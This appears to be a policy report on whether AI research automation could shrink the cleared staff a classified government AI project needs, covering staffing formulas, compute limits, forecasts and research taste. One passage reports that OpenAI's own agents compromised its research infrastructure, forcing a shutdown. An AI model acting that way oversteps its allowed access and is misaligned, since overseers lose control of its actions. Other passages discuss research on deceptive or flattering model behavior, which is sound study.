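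An AI system classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed more often on the tasks that were hard to judge, the published success rates are too high. A one-line correction and an hour of rescue work also count as the same kind of event in the data, although they have very different effects on how many people a project needs.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

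If AI has taken over a large part of research, one might expect models to be improving faster. Fist and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether they are. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line. Epoch AI, which tests models from many companies and sells none of its own, had seen no recent speedup as of August 2026.

AI may be contributing a lot even if the pace of progress has not changed. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might have slowed without AI. Progress may also depend on things that agents cannot supply. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its figures on agent use, because its researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and those tasks will become the new bottlenecks. At Anthropic, human review of AI-written code already limits the pace, The Decoder reports.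 Computing power is another constraint. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but its supply of chips had also grown significantly, so the increase cannot be attributed to agents alone.

The best-known outside measure of what AI agents can do has become hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Fist and colleagues cite METR's January 2026 data to claim that horizons double roughly every seven months. In that release, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The seven-month figure is a long-run average that includes years of slower growth. Planners would reach very different conclusions about 2028 depending on which figure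 they used.

Anthropic reports in its June paper that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon to be "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

The horizon is also much shorter if an agent must succeed more than half the time. When Chan and colleagues wrote their paper, earlier in 2026, the most advanced model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert coder 70 minutes. That model is older than Mythos Preview, so the two models' figures cannot be compared directly. But an agent that fails at half its long tasks needs someone who can identify the failures. Software tasks are also the part of research that AI does best, and Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mostly leave out generating ideas and choosing among them.

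A lab's security rules can also reduce how much AI research it does. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training because it had found that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much heavier restrictions. The computing power it used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The drop also included OpenAI's two-week pause in training its latest models.

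In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, its most capable model, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and moved work on it into a more secure environment. Over the following week, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the loss. A classified project would have to work under strict security from its first day and might not have less restricted models to switch to, so the productivity figures from commercial labs may be too optimistic for it.

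### Staff numbers at the labs

The most direct test of the staffing argument is whether labs that use AI heavily now employ fewer people. The best evidence is in Anthropic's prospectus, because a company can face legal action over false statements in one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. During that period, by Anthropic's account, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it.

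In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic also spent about 3.5 times as much on staff as a year earlier, $1.711 billion, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That was slightly less than in the previous quarter, but nearly two thirds of it was stock-based pay, so the dip does not mean that the company cut jobs.

Anthropic expects a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more, but its own hiring does not yet fit that pattern.

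But staff numbers are an imperfect test, because the 5,300 people include salespeople, lawyers and many others who do no research. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, and a company whose sales grow that fast needs more people to serve its customers, however much of its research AI does. The number of researchers could have grown much more slowly than the company as a whole, or faster.

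Competition also gives a company reason to use any time it saves for more research. According to a passage of Anthropic's prospectus quoted in the OnlyCFO newsletter's *Anthropic's S-1*, models released in the six months to September 30 brought in over 80% of revenue in the last three of those months. A company in that position has to keep replacing its products. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI improve itself, and that the company claims it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

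If AI doubles what each researcher can do and a company wants four times as much research, it will need twice as many researchers, even though each project needs half as many. An outsider who saw only the staff numbers would miss the labor that automation had saved. The government could also feel pressure to do more research if it saw itself in a race with China, but it could instead decide to build one model with a fixed budget and a small team.

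Revenue per employee seems to support the opposite conclusion, but much of its rise at Anthropic comes from customers buying more of the company's AI, and would have happened even if AI had done none of the research behind it. Anthropic's figure rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. TechRadar puts Meta's at $3.2 million and Google's at $2.5 million.

Chan and colleagues propose several measures that would show more clearly how much AI research AI now does. These include the number of researchers (counted separately from other staff), how researchers divide their time, and the share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital instead of wages. Anthropic's accounts allow only a rough version of the last measure. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, almost three times the $3.2 billion it spent on personnel. Both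 sums include the cost of serving customers, so the ratio for research alone could be quite different.

Less is known about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside groups use public sources to estimate how many researchers the labs have.

Very small teams built frontier models before AI agents could do much research. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek each credited fewer than 200 people on such a model. Anthropic was already building frontier models at the end of 2024 with about 940 employees in total. A classified project could therefore have worked with a few hundred technical staff even without recent automation, if it could hire equally good people. Any reduction in staff from automation would start from that already small number.

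The clearest signs that people are doing less of the work are at the junior level. OpenAI's office hours are one example, although the staff who ran them kept their jobs and moved to other work. Internships may be another. In The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, a reporter describes young AI PhDs lining up at OpenAI's conference booth and writes that human internships at the company are likely to be in short supply. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told the reporter that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human intern for most tasks.

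A conference remark is weak evidence about hiring, but it fits the other findings, because interns mostly do well-defined tasks under someone else's direction. If automation replaces people like these first, it will initially do little to help with the hardest part of staffing a classified project, which is finding experienced researchers who can get a clearance.

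## From automated work to fewer staff

If AI systems did 80% of a lab's research work, the lab would still need more than 20% of its researchers. People would have to check the AI systems' output, and managers might use the time saved to do more research instead of cutting staff.

### A staffing formula

A simple formula, devised for this report, illustrates how these effects combine. The numbers that follow are examples, not estimates.

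H = N × s × [(1 − a) + r × a]

- H is the number of researchers the project needs.
- N is the number it would need without AI.
- a is the share of the work that AI does, measured by the time people would have taken to do it.
- r is the review load, the time people spend checking a piece of AI work as a share of the time they would have needed to do it themselves.
- s is the research speed the project wants, compared with today's.

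Inside the brackets, 1 − a is the work people still do themselves, and r × a is the time they spend checking the AI's work.

If AI does 80% of the work on a project that would otherwise need 1,000 researchers, the other 20% takes 200 researchers. If checking the AI's work takes a tenth of the time that doing it would, checking takes 80 more. The project then needs 280 researchers to keep its present speed, a reduction of 72%. Going three times as fast would take 840, a reduction of 16%, and at about 3.6 times its present speed the project would need all 1,000 again.

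| Share of work AI does | Review load | Researchers needed at today's speed | Researchers needed at three times today's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 550 | 1,650 |
| 80% | 10% | 280 | 840 |
| 80% | 30% | 440 | 1,320 |
| 95% | 10% | 145 | 435 |
| 95% | 30% | 335 | 1,005 |
| 100% | 10% | 100 | 300 |

Even when AI does all the work, the project needs 100 people to check it. As a approaches 1, H falls only to r × N × s. The more work AI does, the more the review load matters. When AI does 95% of the work, raising the load from 10% to 30% more than doubles the staff. The 10% is a placeholder, and the true load could be much higher.

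The percentage saving is smaller when staff outside research are counted. If the project also has 2,000 cleared guards, technicians, managers and other staff whose jobs AI research automation does not touch, the total falls from 3,000 to 2,280, or 24%, at today's speed, and to 2,840, or 5%, at three times that speed. But researchers are much harder to find among citizens than guards or electricians are, so needing 720 fewer of them would help more than 24% suggests.

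In November 2026, OpenAI published a survey that asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, the typical researcher would rather be on a team of six with agents than a team of ten without them. In the formula, with a review load of 10%, a 40% cut in headcount corresponds to AI doing about 44% of the work. The question was hypothetical, so this is only a rough estimate.

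In another poll at the company, 27 of 28 researchers preferred help from its newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model together, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This suggests a project could do without some engineers, but a poll of 28 people at the company that makes the model cannot show how many.

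### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but they differ enormously in skill, and AI does not take over their work evenly. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. A team that monitors training runs could shrink long before a team that writes this code. The 280 people who remain in the example would do the work that AI does worst, so the project could not keep just any 280 of its original 1,000.

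Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over, as Infobae notes. The figures also exclude tasks that researchers never gave to an agent, so they don't measure the share of work that AI does.

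Counting what agents achieve can mislead in a similar way. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the low apples, and people still have to pick the higher ones. An agent that finds eight of a project's ten improvements this month has not necessarily done 80% of the work, because the other two may have taken most of the effort.

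*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, distinguishes two ways better AI could help. More efficient systems do more work on the same chips, while more capable systems take over tasks that only people could do before. The model treats research tasks as complements, so extra effort on one cannot fully make up for neglecting another. Under these assumptions, greater efficiency would let a classified project run more agents, but only greater capability would reduce the number of jobs that need cleared people.

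The saving could be larger than the formula gives, because smaller teams need less coordination. A team of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs of people who might need to talk, while a team of 280 has 39,060, about 8% as many. Smaller teams also hold fewer meetings, and each person can know more of the whole design. This would matter in a secret project, where compartments already make it harder for colleagues to share what they know.

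AI workers may need coordination too. One AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) warned that large numbers of AI copies might create work for each other, for example by reviewing each other's code. The researcher said that in ordinary companies, development "actually slows down the more engineers you add". A project with few people and thousands of agents could slow down for the same reason.

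### Speed or a smaller staff

A project that automates research can make the same progress with fewer people or faster progress with the same people. In the example, it could cut its researchers from 1,000 to 280, keep all 1,000 and do about 3.6 times as much research, or choose anything in between.

So far the AI companies have chosen speed over cutting staff. Their total headcount grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says labs will probably use automation to add workers, not to get by with fewer people. It predicts that each lab's "effective" workforce, counting AI systems, will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

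The best outside evidence that a lab has gained speed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its November 5 report, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speedup to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Epoch AI had seen no recent speedup as of August, but it follows many companies, whereas METR could see scores for Anthropic's unreleased models.

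Readers cannot fully check this estimate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed a lot from the published report, partly because details of what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

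Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down while METR was doing this work. A lab that slows down alone falls behind, and so does a lab that cuts staff and keeps its old pace while its rivals cut no one. In the example, those rivals would do 3.6 times as much research. Cutting researchers would also save little compared with what a lab spends on computing.

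Each additional researcher on a classified project needs a clearance and could leak secrets, so a government has a stronger reason than a company to prefer a small team.

But a government would probably start such a project because it feared China would get ahead, or because it wanted a better model than the companies sell. In either case, the speed it needed would depend on its rivals. If the project had to match the 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic, it would need 532 researchers in the example, and at the top of METR's range it would need 784. These numbers are rough because they treat the growth of benchmark scores as a measure of research speed.

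Even keeping today's pace may take more research effort every year. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that a model needs about a third as much computing as it did the year before to reach the same level of ability. The labs' staff and their computing for experiments grew about as fast. If a project needed three times as much research labor each year to keep pace, the 3.6-fold gain in the example would cover only about 14 months of growth. If it needed twice as much, the gain would last about 22 months. The labor a project needs probably grows more slowly than this, because some of the new staff went into sales and the added computing also contributed to the progress. Still, a team that stayed small would depend on its AI systems continuing to improve.

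### Computing power as a limit

Research also needs chips. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running it may take thousands of chips for days. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A government that bought only enough chips for the final run would have a small part of what its researchers needed.

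The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, and labs respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The two inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1, in which case a lab short of one can largely make do with more of the other. At zero, a lab must use them in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, where extra drivers are no use without more taxis.

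Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write total research effort as

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research computing, L is research labor from people and AI together, γ is the weight on computing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

How much AI labor raises research effort depends heavily on σ. Suppose computing and labor have equal weight, computing stays fixed, and AI multiplies labor by 900. Research effort then rises 240-fold if σ = 2 and 30-fold if σ = 1. If σ = 0.5, it not quite doubles, and no amount of additional AI labor could more than double it.

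Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They checked whether the companies used more computing per employee when pay rose relative to the price of computing. One version of the test compared labor with the raw amount of research computing. The other compared labor with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that this computing could support, to account for experiments growing as models do.

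| Data used | Elasticity, raw computing | Elasticity, frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for hidden causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimates of the elasticity are 2.58, which implies that AI labor could replace a great deal of computing, and −0.10, which implies that it could replace almost none. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

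The two methods disagree because they measure the price of computing differently. Raw computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. Over the same years, frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs kept paying for these experiments, which does not look like substitution.

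When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated computing prices, their raw-computing estimate fell to 0.89, which suggests complements rather than substitutes, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be slightly above 1, the dividing line between the two.

The data are also thin. The main estimates use 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the pay figures come from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates, but if the ratio rose or fell over the years, both estimates could be wrong. Both researchers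 later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the results inconclusive.

Researchers' expectations fall between the extremes. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would provide 900 times as much mental labor, and the chips to run the copies would be added to the usual supply. The interviewees thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit.

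| Researcher | How long normal progress would take with 900 times the labor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 30 years' progress in 10 |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in about 4 months; 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 |

The researchers disagreed most about whether using chips more cleverly could make up for the shortage of them. Researcher 3 thought that better allocation of staff and chips could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, but was very uncertain, while researcher 4 said it did not matter very much. Several expected large gains from small experiments, where writing the code takes longer than running it. But some techniques work only at large scale, so a hundred small tests cannot always replace a big one.

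The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional contacts and thought the sample probably leaned toward people who expect fast progress. The interviews also took place before agents did much research. In the same November survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its headcount to keep the agents. Losing 30% of the computing therefore seemed about as bad as losing 40% of the people, which suggests that computing was the scarcer input.

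Agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. By October the median researcher there used $2,400 of agent computing a day at the prices customers pay, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A classified project that replaced people with agents would need chips for them as well as for its experiments.

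If a shortage of chips limits a project to 1.5 times today's speed, adding researchers cannot make it faster, and in the example the project needs only 420 of them. It therefore has less reason to keep a large staff. But it would also be slower than its rivals, and the quality of its few experiments would depend heavily on the people who chose them.

### Whether a small team could keep accelerating

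A small secret project would benefit most if AI systems could speed up their own improvement indefinitely without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and they estimate how close the companies are to it. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, which then finds better algorithms faster. The acceleration sustains itself when the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

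- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort. They estimate it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, when efficiency rises by a given proportion. They estimate it at about 6.5.
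- The response of research to capability is how much research effort grows when models gain one point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

The loop sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

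Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 9% compounded over 16 points is about fourfold. Cunningham's team thinks the staff very likely overestimated their gain, so the true figure per point is probably lower, but the team also thinks it is rising.

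Newer self-reports are much higher. In METR's November report, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A gain of 15% per point compounds to a doubling in five points, so the reports would meet the threshold if the internal model scores no more than five points above Mythos 5. But these too are people's estimates of their own productivity, and total research output also depends on computing power.

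The paper's estimate is therefore weak evidence that a small team would slow down. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list ways the acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, training compute and chips for experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR's later study of Anthropic found no sign of major bottlenecks, according to The Indian Express.

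AI progress may also accelerate only in some areas. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check easily, such as software and mathematics, than in messier skills. A project building an AI system for military planning or intelligence work could have excellent automated engineers and still need people to judge whether its models were getting better at the job.

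### Forecasts and clearance times

A TS/SCI clearance takes six months to a year or more, so officials starting a project must decide how many people to clear before they know how much of the work AI will be able to do when those people arrive.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, unlike the company's current "research intern." OpenAI says humans would supervise the system, so the company would still need staff if it met the target. The 2028 date is the company's goal, not an independent forecast.

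The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030, as AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports. A company with an Automated Coder could still need people to choose and interpret experiments.

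Cunningham and colleagues cite two other forecasts. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In August 2025, METR asked a panel how likely it was that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, said 8%.

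| Who | Milestone | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 (median) |
| Clark | AI that builds its successor on its own | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's experts | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
| METR's superforecasters | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 8% by 2029 |

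The panel answered before most of the progress the labs reported in 2026, so its numbers may be too low. Clark and OpenAI have a commercial interest in fast progress. The milestones also differ too much for an average to be useful.

Even on the faster forecasts, people who applied for clearances in December 2026 would start work before AI could do most of the research. If officials waited to apply for clearances until OpenAI met its target, the first people would not arrive until about September 2028. Officials would be accepting a delay of well over a year to avoid clearing people they might not need.

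Clearing too few people would be a worse mistake than clearing too many. Suppose officials planned for AI to do 80% of the work and cleared 280 researchers, but AI did only half. The project would need 550 researchers and would have to wait at least six months for the other 270. Clearing too many would do little harm, except that the extra people would know some of the project's secrets. Officials who cared most about secrecy might therefore accept the risk of a shortage. They could reduce that risk with the reserve corps that the Institute for Law & AI recommends, if its members learned nothing about the project until it needed them.

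### The order of events

A classified project would need the most researchers at the start, before it had AI systems able to replace many of those researchers. It could use the AI companies' released models, but their most capable systems are unreleased. METR traced Anthropic's recent speedup to such internal models.

The government could build a comparable model itself or take a copy from a company. If it built one with weaker tools that did only half the work, it would need 550 researchers in the example instead of 280, and it would need all of them until it caught up.

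Taking a copy would be faster. It would probably happen in this order.

1. A company's existing staff, most of whom presumably have no clearance, train the model.
2. The government obtains the model weights, along with the software and instructions that make the model useful for research.
3. Cleared engineers install all of this on secure computers and rebuild the tools that the agents need.
4. The agents start doing research inside the secure facility, and people check how well they do it.
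5. The project works out which jobs it can leave to the agents and stops filling them.

Any staff savings come only at the last step. Everyone who worked on the first step already knows how the model works, including foreign nationals who could not join the project. The government could keep the project's later discoveries secret, but not the design the project started from.

The copy would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic finished training one internal model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express. A project that took the July model would have been two models behind by the end of October. It would have to keep taking copies from the company until its own agents could improve their successors as fast as the company could. Until then, the few hundred people inside the secure facility would depend on the thousands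 outside it.

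## Research taste and the people who remain

In the earlier example, AI did 80% of the work and 280 researchers stayed on to do the rest and check the results. Much of the remaining work would probably depend on research taste, meaning good judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. If AI systems lack that judgment, a classified AI project could do without most of its programmers and still depend on a few people who might not be able to get security clearances.

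### How taste raises output

Suppose two teams each have enough chips for ten large experiments a month. One finds a useful improvement in one experiment out of ten, and the other in three. The second team gets three times as many improvements from the same chips, however fast either team writes code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore measures taste as a multiplier on computing power. A researcher who needs half as much computing power as an expert to reach the same result has twice the expert's taste.

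Taste becomes more valuable as AI labor becomes cheaper. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, adding AI workers could at most double research effort. Doubling the team's taste has the same effect as doubling its computing power, so it would raise that limit from two to four times the original effort.

Researchers disagree about how much a team could gain by choosing experiments better. In Forethought's interviews with lab researchers, one thought that a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest, so a team that could identify them would gain a great deal. Another thought that many people already choose experiments very well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

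Research taste is central to the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model. In the model, automated coding lets a company run more experiments until it runs short of chips, and better taste lets it learn more from each experiment. The milestone after the Automated Coder is the Superhuman AI Researcher, a system whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the model, a company with such a system no longer needs human researchers.

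Between these two milestones, a classified project would need cleared research leaders but few cleared programmers. If that period lasted only a few months, it could end before leaders who applied for clearances at its start received them.

### Problems with a clear score

AI systems do best when someone else has chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data, and kept the details secret so no model could have seen them. Each participant, human or AI, had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and only described the experiments they wanted. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for all of them, so their own coding skill made no difference.

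The 24 human experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best result as the standard. The best of the 20 models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed a little under half as much computing as the best expert. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a person.

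The tasks were easier to score than most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest human participants first measured how much results varied at random, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

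In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a larger test that Anthropic ran on AI safety problems. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deceiving or flattering users, and picked benchmarks to measure each. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for training methods that reduced the behavior in small models. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents could see one another's results.

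For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and Anthropic's team implemented it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. The human researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at frontier labs might have done better.

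A second experiment in the same study is more relevant to taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, a classified project might gain little from having an experienced researcher choose a starting direction for its agents. But people had still chosen the problems and the benchmarks.

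### Open-ended problems

AI systems do much worse when they must decide themselves what counts as a good answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling a language model's personality. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

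An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

| Criterion | Personality question | Tables question |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
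| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People helped only with matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

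The two agents went wrong after their first ideas ran into trouble. They abandoned the ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then wrote papers reporting that nothing had worked. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents had more than half of their model credit left at the end.

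Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, although the agent used its whole budget in just over two days. This makes it less likely that the failures came from one company's model or software.

The evidence is only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, and both companies have since released better models.

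*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested newer models in October, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read a recent research paper, proposed five small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Other agents then ran every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results. Of the 415 proposals, the auditors and a separate novelty check found 194 to be sound, valuable and new. But 44% of all the proposals appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone.

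The models were better at proposing experiments than at choosing among them. The experiment a model ranked highest matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the model had written down first. AI systems made the final judgments, so the results may reflect their blind spots.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four AI research fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another.

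Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their origin gave the lowest ratings to those with ideas that no human paper shared, though a proposal that no one has pursued might still be good. The agents often found the same topics as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete methods. Several of the models were small and cheap, so the best systems might do better.

### Predicting results

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out does not need to run it. In an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Chan and colleagues, models sometimes beat experts at judging which of two ideas would do better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends this by training small models to make the same kind of prediction, so that a lab could discard weak ideas before using chips to test them.

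Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their main study. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that each score would match the previous experiment's and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

Predicting a score is only part of taste. Kanke found that agents forecast the outcomes of their own proposed experiments better than a simple base rate, but not measurably better than a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the plans. The research the agents had done while developing their ideas therefore did not seem to improve their judgment.

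### Dependence on a few people

These tests suggest that AI will replace people who carry out well-defined work before it replaces people who decide what work to do. The labs appear to divide the work the same way. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no sign of agents choosing the research program or controlling the budget at any of the four frontier labs it covered. At OpenAI, people also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

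A classified project would therefore need fewer clearances but depend more on each person. Suppose ten people in a lab of 1,000 have three times the taste of their colleagues, roughly the gap the AI Futures Project has assumed between a lab's best and median researchers. If everyone chooses their own experiments, replacing those ten with ordinary researchers lowers the lab's output by about 2%. If the ten choose the experiments for everyone, replacing them lowers output by two thirds. Automation moves a project toward the second situation because the agents carry out whatever experiments the leaders choose.

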